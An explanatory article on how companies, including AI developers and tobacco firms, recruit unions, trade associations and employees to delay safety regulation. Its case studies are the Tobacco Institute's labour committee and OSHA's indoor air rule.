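# Industry coalitions with labour and trade groups to delay AI safety regulation

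## How companies recruit allies against safety rules, and why

Governments set safety rules for whole industries, such as limits on the dust building workers may breathe, restrictions on where people may smoke, and tests that companies must run before releasing an AI model. Companies that would have to comply often oppose such rules, and often prefer not to do so alone. They bring in trade associations (bodies funded by company dues that lobby in the name of an industry or of business generally), unions, contractors or their own staff. A recruited ally is any group that a company brings into its campaign, whether or not the company pays it.

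Most research on this practice concerns industries other than AI. Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, reviewed 35 papers on tobacco, alcohol, processed food and gambling companies and found much the same methods in all four industries. Alliances with suppliers, chambers of commerce and trade unions make up a large part of their list. They write as critics and call the whole activity a corruption of democracy, so their account leans towards seeing allies as tools. But a union that testifies against a rule may have held that view long before any company approached it. Their point that an alliance can hide a clash of interests between the company and its ally is still useful for judging any such partnership.

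In the United States, AI companies have found allies among the building trades unions, which represent electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and other construction workers. These unions' federation is North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU). The companies and the unions share an interest in data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Unions as a whole have no single position on AI regulation, however. Most building trades unions also belong to the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, and much of the rest of organised labour wants tighter rules on AI.

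### Five ways of recruiting

A labour-management committee is a standing body that employers and unions run jointly. Many deal with training or workplace problems, but a committee can also lobby, as did the one that US tobacco manufacturers set up with unions in 1984. The employers supply money and consultants, while the unions supply their name, officers who will testify, and introductions to other unions. This arrangement has a legal advantage because section 186 of title 29 of the U.S. Code (2022) makes it a crime for an employer to pay a union that represents its workers, with listed exceptions that include jointly run committees. Prosecutors who suspect abuse of a committee must prove a wilful violation and an intent to benefit someone, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2407*, which is more than they must prove for some other illegal payments.

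A company can also offer work. A union-labour agreement commits a building project to union workers or union terms, and a training grant helps to pay for apprentices. Neither has to mention politics. According to the Associated Press' *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026), unions have negotiated an agreement of this kind for a data-centre campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan, and Google points to a $10 million grant to a union-backed training programme for electricians. Union members also turn up at council meetings and statehouses to answer complaints about water, noise and electricity bills, which company executives rarely do in public. An official of the construction unions' council in central Ohio estimates that data centres account for at least 40% of the hours its members work. Unions with that much at stake would probably turn up without a grant, so it is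 hard to say how much difference a grant makes.

Dues to a trade association are the most routine of the five. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* shows that the consulting company paid $350,000 to the Business Roundtable, of which 24% went on lobbying, and $204,500 to the National Association of Manufacturers, of which 25% did. For sums that are small to a large company, a member gets professional lobbyists and a name that stands for a whole industry. The lobbying share understates the political use of the money, because US lobbying rules do not cover polling, advertising or payments to coalitions. MapLight, a group that tracks money in politics, searched the tax returns of almost 100 trade organisations and non-profits for this unregulated spending. According to The Intercept's *Business Group Spending on Lobbying in Washington* (2019), which reported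 the results, business groups actually spend at least twice as much on lobbying in Washington as they publicly report.

Companies also recruit their own employees. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez commissioned a telephone poll of 1,032 US workers in 2015 and reported the results in The Monkey Cage's *U.S. companies are pressuring their workers on how to lobby and vote* (2018). Roughly a quarter said they had heard about politics from their bosses. The response rate was only 6.7%, and the figure covers a whole working life. Hertel-Fernandez's *Turning Americans into "Employee Voters"* puts the share contacted in the previous two years at about 5%. Companies provide information, a ready-made letter and sometimes paid time, and employees send letters to legislators, vote and attend rallies. Software lets managers see who has sent the letter, and most private-sector workers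 in the US have little legal protection if they refuse. Some will agree with their employer anyway, since they may lose their jobs if a rule costs the company money. But an employee's letter is weaker evidence of an independent opinion than a union's testimony, because a union elects its own officers and the employer cannot dismiss them. Companies can approach contractors in the same way, as ride-hailing companies did with their drivers.

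A few firms can pay for a campaign under a new name, covering advertising, polling and staff while their partners provide spokespeople and members. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes a current example, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which Blackstone, OpenAI, other companies and several construction unions back to prevent bans on new data centres. Some other groups have had much less independent support. *Grass Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (Walker, 2012) recounts how tobacco firms supported both the National Smokers' Alliance and the later Citizens for Tobacco Rights. To tell the two kinds of group apart, it helps to ask whether the partners existed before the campaign, have their own money and could leave.

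### What an ally is worth

The most obvious benefit of recruiting allies is credibility. When a company warns that a rule will destroy jobs, legislators know that the company would also have to pay to comply with it. The same warning carries more weight from the people who hold the jobs. In a 2016 survey of 101 senior congressional aides, which Hertel-Fernandez ran with two colleagues, the aides said they took letters from employees very seriously as a guide to what constituents thought. Companies seem to recognise this. Among managers at businesses with a political action committee (a fund for campaign donations), 25% named mobilising employees as their most effective strategy, while 17% named the donations. These are managers' opinions and don't prove that either strategy works. The Monkey Cage article also describes how oil companies mobilised their workers against a 2014 Alaskan ballot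 measure to repeal tax cuts on oil production, and suggests that the measure may have failed partly for that reason.

Unions also reach legislators whom companies cannot easily influence, because Democrats who would discount a technology company's lobbyist have often won office with union help. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that fellow Democrats were slow to support her bill to regulate data centres, while a bill she considered weaker had union backing.

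Geography is another reason to recruit allies. AI developers have most of their staff in a few large cities, and most legislators represent other places. A national union has local branches in many districts, and a broad trade association has member firms in nearly all of them. Hertel-Fernandez notes that the National Association of Manufacturers advises members to invite politicians to their factories to meet constituents.

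An ally can also publicly take a position that a company does not want to take itself. The medical device makers' association AdvaMed supported a Republican health bill in 2017 because it would have abolished a tax on devices, although the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 24 million Americans would lose health insurance. InsuranceNewsNet's *That trade group endorsement?* cites this as a position that could have damaged the image of any single company that took it. According to the blog Crooks and Liars (2012), a weaker source that quotes the magazine *National Journal*, the health insurers' association gave the US Chamber of Commerce about $100 million in 2009 and 2010 to fight a health reform that insurers said in public they favoured. Unpopular industries have the most to gain from letting allies speak for them, and this now applies to data centres in some places. Nichols reported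 that 67% of respondents in an Ohio poll from the industry's own side had an unfavourable opinion of data centres.

### Why unlike groups end up on the same side

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known explanation of such alliances. Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that both groups support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists do so on moral grounds, and bootleggers because their legal competitors must shut for the day. The two groups never need to meet. Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that neither moral appeal nor campaign money is enough alone, and that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. His best illustration is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental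 groups and also the producers of dirty eastern coal, since buyers had lost a reason to switch to cleaner western coal.

Yandle was explaining how rules come into being. A company that recruits an ally usually wants to stop a rule, so his theory has to be reversed. The company wants to avoid a cost, and the ally supplies a reason that people can state publicly, such as protecting jobs or workers' right to bargain over their own conditions. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later paper by another government economist, similarly extends the idea to deregulation and finds that the winning moral argument varies a good deal from one administration to the next.

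Even so, a union doesn't fit the role of Baptist well, because its members' wages may depend on the outcome. Yandle himself put labour beside industry among the groups that want protection from losses. A company and a union that campaign together may both be bootleggers, one of whom has the more sympathetic case. They also have an advantage that Yandle's original pair lacked, since opponents of a bill can stop it by winning at any one stage, whether in committee, in either chamber, at the governor's desk or perhaps in court.

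Political scientist Matto Mildenberger uses the term "double representation" for an industry's influence in parties on both the left and the right. According to a summary by his university, UC Santa Barbara, polluting industries are represented on the left by unions that fear job losses and on the right by business associations that oppose costs. Mildenberger argues in *Carbon Captured* (2020) that governments therefore accommodated polluters in climate policy whichever party held power. This did not always block the policy. Norway introduced a carbon tax early, but shielded politically connected polluters from its costs.

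How far this applies to AI depends on the rule. Coal miners and steelworkers stood to lose existing jobs in the industries the policy would regulate. AI developers employ few union members, and the jobs they offer organised labour are mostly in construction, so they can expect double representation on proposals to limit construction. A rule about testing models seems unlikely to make any large union fear for its members' jobs. Mildenberger also found that climate policy divided workers in carbon-dependent industries from workers elsewhere. Something similar may be happening over AI, and Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes the construction unions' alliance with business as a source of strain within the labour movement.

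### The forms that delay takes

A campaign against a safety rule can pay for itself even if it only delays the rule. If compliance would cost a hypothetical company $10 million a year, a two-year delay would save it $20 million. An election during the delay may also produce a legislature that repeals the rule.

The simplest way to delay regulation is for the legislature to keep a law but postpone the date its requirements take effect, sometimes more than once. Legislators may also remove a bill's requirements before passing it and leave only a study by a task force that will report in a year or two. Until then, opponents can say that acting would be premature.

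Where a law leaves the details to an agency, opponents can prolong the rulemaking. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and then issue a final rule. Requests for more hearings or new cost estimates add months, and Ulucanlar and colleagues list mass written submissions as a way to overwhelm the process. Once the rule is final, opponents can sue and ask a court to suspend it during the case, so even a losing case may delay the rule. Ulucanlar and colleagues also find that some companies sue with little prospect of winning because a lawsuit can deter other governments from trying similar rules.

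Pre-emption means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules. It doesn't have to cause delay, since the higher level may set a good rule itself. But if Congress barred states from regulating AI and passed no federal standard, companies would have no rule to follow until Congress returned to the subject. A moratorium on states' AI laws is a temporary version of this. The word "moratorium" can be confusing because it is also used for a pause on building data centres, which restrains the industry instead of freeing it from rules.

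Companies may ask for more time in good faith, because technical standards may not be ready or because small firms may struggle with a date that large ones can meet. How they use the extra time is better evidence of their motives, since some prepare to comply and others go back to the legislature to have the rule removed.

### Three kinds of AI rule

Developer safety rules give the companies that build the most capable AI models duties such as testing the models, publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. These rules bind few companies directly.

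Decision duties apply to organisations that use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. These organisations must typically tell the person that AI is involved, check the system for bias and offer an appeal. Because the duties cover employers, banks, landlords and hospitals, many of which have never built a model, they concern general business associations as well as technology companies.

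Construction unions have worked against limits on data centres, including bans on construction, conditions on power and water, and the removal of tax breaks. The Associated Press lists a proposed statewide moratorium on building data centres in Maine, which has since been vetoed; proposed standards in Illinois that would have required data centres to supply their own energy; and an attempt to end Virginia's sales tax exemption. As described, none of the three would have changed how a developer tests a model or how an employer screens applicants.

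An electricians' union can therefore fight a ban on building data centres, support a rule on AI in hiring because its members apply for jobs too, and have no view on safety testing. An association of start-ups might oppose safety testing and have no interest in where companies build data centres. Evidence that an ally opposed one kind of rule doesn't show its position on the others. An ally that opposes a ban may also still support some limits on data centres. The coalition that Law360 describes, for example, is asking for what it calls "common-sense" regulation of their development.

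A single bill sometimes combines limits on data-centre construction with demands for AI safeguards. Nichols notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting all new data-centre construction in the United States until AI safeguards are in place. A construction union that lobbied against their bill to protect its members' work would also help defeat a demand for AI safeguards, whatever it thought of them.

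## Tobacco companies and the unions, 1984 to the late 1990s

The fullest record of companies recruiting unions against health rules comes from the US cigarette makers. A legal settlement made their internal files public, and more than 40 million pages are now online, including memos about the unions they worked with. The files are good evidence of what the companies wanted and spent, but weaker evidence of results, because the lobbyists who wrote many of the memos wanted to impress the companies that paid them. Levin (1988), in *Buying Innocence by Association*, checked some of the lobbyists' claims at the time. In one memo, they said they had influenced the choice of a new director for Citizens for Tax Justice, a labour-backed group that campaigns on taxes. The job had only one candidate, and both he and the outgoing director denied that the lobbyists were involved.

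Those lobbyists worked for the Tobacco Institute, the trade association of most large US cigarette makers, which had a budget of more than $29 million in 1986. The institute worried about higher excise taxes (taxes on a particular product, here cigarettes) and limits on smoking indoors, two measures that later research found reduced smoking more than the others studied. But an industry that still disputed whether smoking caused disease had little credibility when arguing against either measure, and liberal politicians were more likely to listen to a union.

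### A committee of five unions

In 1984 the institute and the Bakery, Confectionery and Tobacco Workers' union formed the Tobacco Industry Labor Management Committee, which the institute paid for. Balbach, Barbeau and colleagues (2005), in *Political Coalitions for Mutual Advantage*, reviewed the internal papers and found that the institute relied on the committee's unions to resist smoke-free workplace rules. They say the committee succeeded partly because it also served the unions' own interests.

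The machinists, the sheet metal workers, the carpenters, and the firemen and oilers also belonged to the committee. All four unions had some members in the tobacco industry. According to figures Levin obtained from the unions, these made up less than half of one per cent of the four unions' combined membership, while the tobacco workers' union had 17,000 tobacco workers among its 135,000 members. Jobs in cigarette factories therefore explain why the tobacco workers' union joined, but the carpenters probably had another reason.

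The committee had four functions, according to a May 1987 update from the institute's president, Samuel Chilcote, to the institute's executive committee (Chilcote, 1987, *LMC Update*). It lobbied and briefed elected officials, mostly federal. It discouraged liberal and labour coalitions from taking positions against tobacco. It also built support for the industry's positions throughout the labour movement and communicated with the general public.

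Efforts to discourage other groups are the easiest to overlook, because a union that decides to stay out of a fight leaves no record like the transcript of a union's testimony. The cigarette makers expected most health groups to oppose them whatever they did, so labour's silence may have been worth almost as much to them as its support.

In its minutes for June 1986, the Tobacco Industry Labor Management Committee (1986) recorded success in removing excise tax provisions from a federal tax bill. The members worried about bills to restrict smoking at work, resolved to help conduct ventilation studies, and looked at a draft kit on workplace smoking for unions. According to a memo that Levin quotes, institute staff got a friendly reception in February 1987 at the winter meeting of AFL-CIO leaders, most of whom they had found openly hostile three years earlier.

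By the institute's own count, only 54 of the 468 state bills it opposed in 1986 passed, and only 62 of 436 in 1987. These figures do not show that the unions made a difference, because most bills in American legislatures fail anyway.

### Turning smoking into a labour question

Unions had no reason to campaign for cigarette sales as such, so the institute had to find arguments that union members would recognise as their own. To win labour's support on the issue of smoking in public places, wrote Susan Stuntz, a vice president of the institute, "we had to redefine it". The institute first presented smoking limits as a matter of collective bargaining, and later as one of indoor air quality.

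A union could oppose smoking bans on bargaining grounds even if it had no view about cigarettes. Employers must generally negotiate working conditions with their workers' union. An employer that bans smoking without negotiating has changed those conditions on its own, and may try the same with breaks or shifts. A law that requires a ban removes the subject from negotiation.

The committee put this argument into a booklet for workers. It suggested that employers used smoking rules as a "smokescreen" to avoid safety improvements and liability for industrial disease, and reminded readers that "a boss is still a boss". The booklet carried the seals of the five unions but not the name of the institute, which Levin found had paid for it.

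The AFL-CIO took a similar position. Its *Statement by the AFL CIO Executive Council on Smoking and the Workplace* (1986) responded to the US Surgeon General's 1985 report on smoking and the workplace. The statement objected that the report played down the dangers of toxic substances at work, and warned that employers might use the report as an excuse not to clean up workplaces or not to hire smokers. Chilcote sent the text to the institute's executive committee the same day. The covering memo, *AFL-CIO Resolution On Workplace Smoking* (Chilcote, 1986), credited the proposal to the AFL-CIO and the unions on the tobacco committee, according to the archive's summary. The industry's allies thus contributed to the resolution, though the federation had already opposed smoke-free workplace rules for several years.

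Under the bargaining argument, unions could object to how an employer imposed a smoking limit, but not to a limit that had been properly negotiated. The argument also did not address health. The argument about indoor air dealt with both problems. Office air can contain mould, solvents, formaldehyde and fumes from outside, and poor ventilation makes all of them worse. On this view, tobacco smoke was only one pollutant among many, and an employer who banned smoking had chosen the cheapest response and left the other pollutants in place. The proper remedy was better ventilation, which would also let people keep smoking. Stuntz noted that this argument widened labour's interest from bargaining to health and safety, and to new jobs.

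Much of this was true, which made it effective. Unions had campaigned about workplace toxins for years, and many employers did neglect their ventilation. But it was misleading to suggest that cleaning up other pollutants was an alternative to limiting smoke, since an employer could do both.

The institute's argument against excise taxes needed less adjustment, because labour already disliked them. A hypothetical tax of $1 a pack would cost someone who smokes a pack a day $365 a year, which is 1.8% of a $20,000 income but less than 0.4% of a $100,000 income. Economists call such a tax regressive because it takes a larger share of income from people who earn less. Cigarette taxes were especially regressive, since working-class Americans smoked more than professionals did. The institute tried to shift attention from cigarettes to the people paying the tax.

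The institute also supported groups that campaigned for other taxes. Unions and left-leaning groups wanted governments to raise money for social programmes, so it could not simply ask them to oppose a source of revenue. It helped Citizens for Tax Justice publicise its annual list of corporations that paid little or no tax, and the committee gave that group about $3,000 a month, nearly 15% of the group's budget. Although the institute represented some of the country's most profitable companies, a general campaign for higher business taxes presumably worried cigarette makers less than a cigarette tax did.

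In September 1987, 14 unions published advertisements against proposed excise tax increases, again with the institute's money. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, ran the advertisement and on another page attacked it for not disclosing who had paid. Ray Scannell, an official of the tobacco workers' union, told Levin that the unions had used industry money to repeat what the labour movement had always said, and asked "who's using who?" Matthew Myers of the Coalition on Smoking OR Health reasonably answered that readers are entitled to know who is speaking to them. They could both be right, since Scannell was defending the unions' sincerity and Myers was complaining about concealment.

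Besides unions, the institute's allies on taxes included brewers and distillers, who also faced excise taxes. *The alcohol industry, the tobacco industry, and excise taxes in the US* describes how the institute became much less visible in policy debates as its reputation declined.

### The Coalition of Labor Union Women

The unions on the committee probably all had mostly male members, and none was a public-sector union. To reach other parts of the labour movement, the institute approached the Coalition of Labor Union Women, which women trade unionists had founded in 1974. By 1985 it had 15,000 members, many of them from public-sector unions. The coalition worked within the AFL-CIO, and its president came to sit on the federation's executive council.

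Between 1988 and 1996 the institute gave the coalition at least $221,500. Some of the money paid for conferences, receptions and recruitment brochures that had nothing to do with smoking, and some supported a project on reproductive rights. In 1989 the public relations firm Ogilvy & Mather and a labour consultant, James Savarese, advised the committee to strengthen the alliance by continuing to support such groups on matters outside its own agenda.

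The coalition in turn gave the institute an audience and a respected name. In 1988 the coalition's president, Joyce Miller, agreed to sponsor the committee's presentations on indoor air at regional and national meetings. After one of these presentations, at a Seattle convention attended by more than 1,200 members, the delegates unanimously passed a resolution calling for air quality standards to be enforced in all workplaces. The following year, the coalition's newsletter ran an article on "sick" buildings that did not mention tobacco smoke.

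The most substantial product was a handbook on workplace hazards, *Is Your Job Making You Sick?* In 1989 the institute set aside $50,000 for such a publication and drafted an outline to discuss with the coalition. The 75-page handbook appeared in 1991 and told readers that restricting smoking would not solve poor air quality and was a misguided shortcut that employers might try. The coalition sent copies to its own chapters, to every AFL-CIO health and safety officer and to unions' safety committees. Other unionists would ask these people about smoke at work, so a few sentences in the handbook probably reached more of the right readers than an advertisement could have.

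The coalition's work on taxes followed the same pattern. *Union Women, the Tobacco Industry, and Excise Taxes* (Balbach and Campbell, 2009) traces the partnership from 1987 to 1997. In May 1990 the coalition released a study of federal taxes and working women, with a section on excise taxes, and sent it to every member of Congress. Ogilvy & Mather had produced the study for the institute, which also drafted newspaper articles for Miller to submit.

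The interests of the institute and the coalition began to diverge in 1993, when President Clinton proposed universal health insurance, to be funded partly by a higher tobacco tax. The coalition supported universal insurance but opposed regressive taxes, so it called for funding the plan through income and payroll taxes instead. The institute contributed $10,000 to a women's conference on universal health care after its consultants assured it that the conference literature and speeches could include a message about progressive financing. The institute was encouraging the coalition to spend some of its effort objecting to the funding for a reform it wanted, though without asking it to give up a belief.

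### What the sheet metal workers stood to gain

The sheet metal workers had a more practical reason to like the argument about indoor air. They make and install ventilation ducts, so if employers and legislators came to see bad air as a ventilation problem, sheet metal contractors would win orders and the workers would get jobs. In 1981 their union and the Sheet Metal and Air Conditioning Contractors' association had founded a joint non-profit body, the National Energy Management Institute (NEMI). According to a 1995 description reproduced in SourceWatch's *National Energy Management Institute*, NEMI represented 134,000 workers and more than 5,000 contractors.

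The tobacco industry gave NEMI more than $6 million during the 1980s and 1990s to establish it as an authority on indoor air, and did not publicly disclose this support. But in 1988 a NEMI spokesman told Levin that the Tobacco Institute was providing about $100,000. NEMI was using the money to train workers to detect indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke and to recommend better ventilation. In a letter, *Continuation of support of NEMI IAQ*, Stuntz (1989) assured a sheet metal workers' official that the committee still backed the training of unionised contractors and technicians.

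Each November the American Cancer Society asks smokers to give up for a day. In 1987 the industry responded with a publicity stunt that used its partnership with the unions. It ran full-page advertisements offering to send a "certified union ventilation contractor" to inspect any of the society's offices. An internal memo defined such a contractor as any member of NEMI. Its author expected the inspectors to find problems, because charities tend to rent cheap and poorly maintained offices. None of the society's offices accepted the offer.

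NEMI was a better ally than a new front group would have been because it predated the tobacco committee, had its own members and knew a good deal about ventilation. But sheet metal workers gained from any rule that required employers to improve ventilation, even one that also banned smoking, while the cigarette makers wanted ventilation only as a substitute for a ban. Their interests therefore diverged somewhat when the federal government proposed a rule that would have required a good deal of ventilation work and also limited smoking.

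### The federal workplace air rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets national safety rules for American workplaces. In May 1987 three public interest groups asked it for an emergency ban on smoking in most indoor workplaces. OSHA refused in 1989, saying it lacked evidence of "grave danger", and a federal court upheld the refusal in 1991. That September, OSHA asked the public for information on indoor air in general. OSHA's *Indoor Air Quality* (1994) reports that the request drew more than 1,200 comments, and that 75% of those that addressed whether to regulate supported some kind of regulation.

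In April 1991, the Tobacco Institute's executive committee approved a plan to oppose federal action on secondhand smoke, according to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*. Research projects presented that August were meant to encourage a ventilation standard and discourage both a smoking ban and a standard requiring separate ventilation for smoking areas. Another industry strategy paper concluded that OSHA would pay more attention to certain labour groups than to tobacco companies, and proposed enlisting those groups.

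In March 1992 the AFL-CIO petitioned OSHA for a rule on indoor air as a whole. Its wording was close to what the institute had been promoting among unions, but it also followed from the federation's long-standing view that smoke was one hazard among many. The cigarette makers, however, hoped that a broad discussion of air quality would spare them a rule. In December the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that secondhand smoke increased the risk of cancer. Worried by the bad publicity, the Tobacco Industry Labor Management Committee (1994) drew up a national strategy in January 1994 to limit the damage and press unions not to support workplace smoking bans.

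OSHA published its proposal on 5 April 1994. Employers would have had to ban smoking indoors or confine it to enclosed rooms with their own exhaust to the outside. In offices and other non-industrial workplaces, they would also have had to write an air quality plan, inspect and maintain their ventilation systems, control other pollutants and train staff. The proposal therefore contained much of what the sheet metal industry might have wanted, but it rejected the tobacco industry's intended use of ventilation. OSHA explained in its analysis that general ventilation, which dilutes smoke with fresh air, was not an adequate way to control exposure.

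OSHA's *Indoor Air Quality; Proposed Rule* (1994) records thirteen written requests for a longer comment period or a later hearing. The agency granted more time and moved the opening of the hearing from 12 July to 20 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OSHA Opens Hearings on Workplace Smoke Ban* (1994), more than 350 speakers had signed up, including a casino association, a postal workers' union, an air traffic controllers' group and a carpet institute. The newspaper also reported that the tobacco lobby was likely to challenge any final rule in court, which could delay it for years.

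The hearings ran for 77 days. Philip Morris took part but withdrew its own experts before they were due to testify, which angered officials who had wanted to ask about the company's internal research. The company objected that lawyers for people suing it could cross-examine its witnesses (Los Angeles Times, *Philip Morris Pulls Its Witnesses From Indoor Air Quality Hearings*), a risk its allies did not face.

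OSHA received more than 100,000 written comments, nearly all of them hostile. Mother Jones' *Secondhand Mail* (1996) reported that the tobacco industry had organised and paid for the letters, and had written many of them itself. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) put the total above 115,000 and also concluded that the industry had solicited most of the comments. In 1991, three-quarters of the relevant comments had favoured regulation, which suggests that such totals are a poor measure of public opinion once a well-funded campaign is under way.

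Researchers later sorted 112 internal industry documents about the rule by the strategies they contained. The industry tried to keep the scientific debate going, delay the agency's decisions, change the scope of the rule, recruit labour and business organisations, and get its position into the news. Delay appeared in 58 of the documents and recruiting labour and business in 42, so delay was clearly a deliberate aim and recruiting allies a large part of the campaign. The counts do not show which strategies worked.

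Allies could be useful at the hearings. *Proposed federal OSHA Indoor Air Quality rule* (Bryan-Jones and Bero, 2000) gives an early, partial count of testimony on the federal rule, with 166 of 238 opposed. *Lessons learned from the tobacco industry's efforts* (Mangurian and Bero, 2000) compares the industry's internal plans with hearing transcripts on another workplace smoking rule. The companies had wanted more businesses to take part and more discussion of economic costs, which would shift attention from smoke to restaurants' revenue. Such campaigns did not always succeed. *Science in regulatory policy making* (Bero, Montini and colleagues, 2001) examines hearings in Maryland and Washington State, which both restricted workplace smoking through their own indoor air rules.

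Nothing further happened at the federal level until 2000, when an anti-smoking group sued OSHA to force a decision. In December 2001, after George W. Bush had replaced Clinton as president, OSHA withdrew the proposal, more than seven and a half years after publishing it. OSHA's *Indoor Air Quality* (2001) gives as reasons that many states, cities and employers had restricted smoking in the meantime and that the agency wanted to spend its resources on other projects. It adds that the parts of the proposal that did not concern smoke had attracted little attention, much of it critical, so there was little evidence to support them.

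The AFL-CIO had asked for a rule covering all indoor air, and the committee had spent years telling unions that smoke was a distraction from other pollutants. Yet when OSHA proposed to control those pollutants, few people offered evidence in favour. The tobacco industry had no further use for ventilation standards once the smoking provisions had stalled, and workers got no federal rule on smoking or on other indoor pollutants.

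The main health groups also supported the withdrawal, so it was not simply a win for the industry. They told the Los Angeles Times that they feared a weak federal rule would pre-empt stronger state and local ones (*OSHA Drops Plan for Smoke-Free Workplace*). They had also been winning smoke-free workplaces without a federal rule. The number of states where such workplaces covered at least 60% of indoor workers rose from two in 1993 to 47 by 1999.

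Delay still harmed some workers, because this progress was uneven. The Organized Labor and Tobacco Control Network's *What Do I Need to Know about Labor Unions and Tobacco?* cites a 1997 National Cancer Institute study in which smoke-free policies covered 54% of white-collar workers, 35% of service workers and 27% of blue-collar workers. A national rule would have mattered most to the workers least likely to be protected already, including many members of the unions on the tobacco committee.

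### Had the industry bought the unions?

The AFL-CIO was already opposing smoke-free workplace rules by 1980, four years before the committee existed, which is the best argument against the claim that the industry bought the unions' position. The tobacco workers' union had urged the federation to oppose the rules, which shows that a union with jobs at stake could influence it without the institute's committee. The Coalition of Labor Union Women was affiliated with the AFL-CIO and would probably have followed its position anyway.

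Disputes over workplace smoking policies offer similar evidence. *Labor Positions on Worksite Tobacco Control Policies* (1997) reviewed 85 arbitration cases, in which an outside arbitrator settles a dispute between a union and an employer, and five charges of unfair labour practices, all published between 1986 and 1994. In most of them, management had imposed a smoking policy by itself and the union had filed a grievance. The unions generally objected to how the employer had adopted the policy rather than to its content. A union that was merely repeating the industry's message would have had no reason to limit its complaint to procedure. The review covers only disputes that became formal cases, so it leaves out workplaces where the two sides agreed.

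Unions also had good reason to be suspicious of employers. *Organized Labor and the Problem of "Smokers' Rights"* draws on newspaper reports, labour board decisions and letters to lobbyists, and finds that some employers used no-smoking rules to discipline union organisers and other troublesome workers. Unions also have a legal duty to represent smokers and non-smokers fairly. The Organized Labor and Tobacco Control Network, which tried to bring unions and health campaigners together, put the smoking rate among blue-collar workers at 36%. A union leader could expect complaints from a large minority of members for supporting a smoking ban, and might also get them from non-smokers for opposing it.

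Union opinion was much more favourable to smoking limits than the committee's activity would suggest. *Local labor unions' positions on worksite tobacco control* (Sorensen, Stoddard and colleagues, 2000) reports a telephone survey of leaders from a national random sample of local unions. In it, 48% of the locals supported bans or restrictions on smoking at work, 8% opposed both, and the other 44% fell in neither group. The survey came out after years of bad news about secondhand smoke, and the same leaders might have answered differently in 1985. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that organised labour as a whole had become an arm of the tobacco industry.

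Flight attendants are the clearest counterexample. They worked in smoke-filled cabins, and their unions supported a federal ban on smoking on aircraft, which forced the AFL-CIO to stay neutral. In 1987 Congress voted for a ban on flights of under two hours, and later extended it to domestic flights of up to six hours. Levin noted that the 1987 vote was the industry's only defeat on 99 bills in that Congress up to then. The AFL-CIO's neutrality may not have decided the vote, but Stuntz was determined afterwards to keep labour on the industry's side. The case also suggests that a union with a direct interest in clean air would not give it up for an alliance other unions had made.

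The institute's money had an effect, though a narrower one than critics sometimes implied. The institute paid for more presentations, studies and advertisements than its allies would have produced alone, and it influenced their content. Without its support, a women's labour group is unlikely to have written a guide to workplace hazards that argued against smoking restrictions while evidence about secondhand smoke was accumulating. Hiding the source of the money also made the unions' agreement look more independent than it was. The unions already held many of these opinions, but the industry helped decide which ones they expressed most often.

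### How the New York coalition fell apart

The institute's approach had worked well in New York, where unions were strong. An industry record, *Enlisted Organized Labor in Opposition to the Proposed 'No Smoking' Legislation*, names the presidents of the state AFL-CIO and New York City's Central Labor Council among the labour leaders recruited against a smoking bill. It also lists unions of firefighters, detectives, public employees, transport workers and musicians, and the state's Building and Construction Trades Council. Few of these unions can have represented cigarette workers. In September 1987 full-page advertisements in New York newspapers attacked a proposed smoking ban on commuter trains in the name of a transport union. They did not mention Philip Morris, which had paid about $80,000 for the campaign. *Newsday* and *Advertising Age* both condemned the campaign when the company's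 role became known.

*Labor and the Tobacco institute's labor management committee in New York State* (Levenstein, Delaurier and colleagues, 2005) follows the coalition from the mid-1980s to its end. By the late 1990s most of New York's unions had come to support measures against tobacco. Levenstein and colleagues attribute the change partly to the growth of public-sector unions, which were generally more favourable to such measures, and partly to individual unions' freedom to set their own policies. Scientists had also learned more about the dangers of tobacco, and the public had become more aware of them.

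Public-sector unions had less reason to accept the industry's argument on taxes, because tax revenue pays their members' wages. A health workers' union even led a successful campaign to raise New York's tobacco tax, with part of the revenue going towards health insurance for the uninsured. The tax was still regressive, but low-paid smokers might now get something in return. The union could also see the benefit of having more insured patients, and the cigarette makers had nothing comparable to offer.

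The bargaining argument weakened as well. *Worksite Tobacco Control Policies and Labor-Management Cooperation and Conflict* describes how state managers, public health professionals and public-sector unions negotiated smoking policies for New York's public workplaces during the 1980s and 1990s, with plenty of conflict. But once employers were willing to negotiate, a union whose only complaint was that it had not been consulted no longer had grounds to object.

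Levenstein and colleagues conclude that for two decades the committee contributed to suspicion between unions and health campaigners that kept them from working together. The campaigners also contributed to this suspicion, often by supporting bans that managers had imposed without consulting anyone. Barbeau, Delaurier and colleagues (2007) found that the two sides had begun cooperating on smoke-free workplaces and on insurance cover for people trying to quit. In Massachusetts, unions of service workers and of hotel and restaurant staff helped to pass workplace smoking bans in Boston, Cambridge and Somerville, and the state AFL-CIO then worked for a statewide law. Unions elsewhere later disagreed over smoking in casinos.

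## Employers' associations, construction unions and the silica dust rule

Two construction unions, the carpenters and the sheet metal workers, sat on the tobacco industry's committee in the 1980s. But construction unions opposed industry over silica dust, another hazard in workplace air. Trade associations of contractors and manufacturers fought a 2016 federal limit on the dust. The building trades unions pushed for the limit, then sued because they thought parts of it were too weak.

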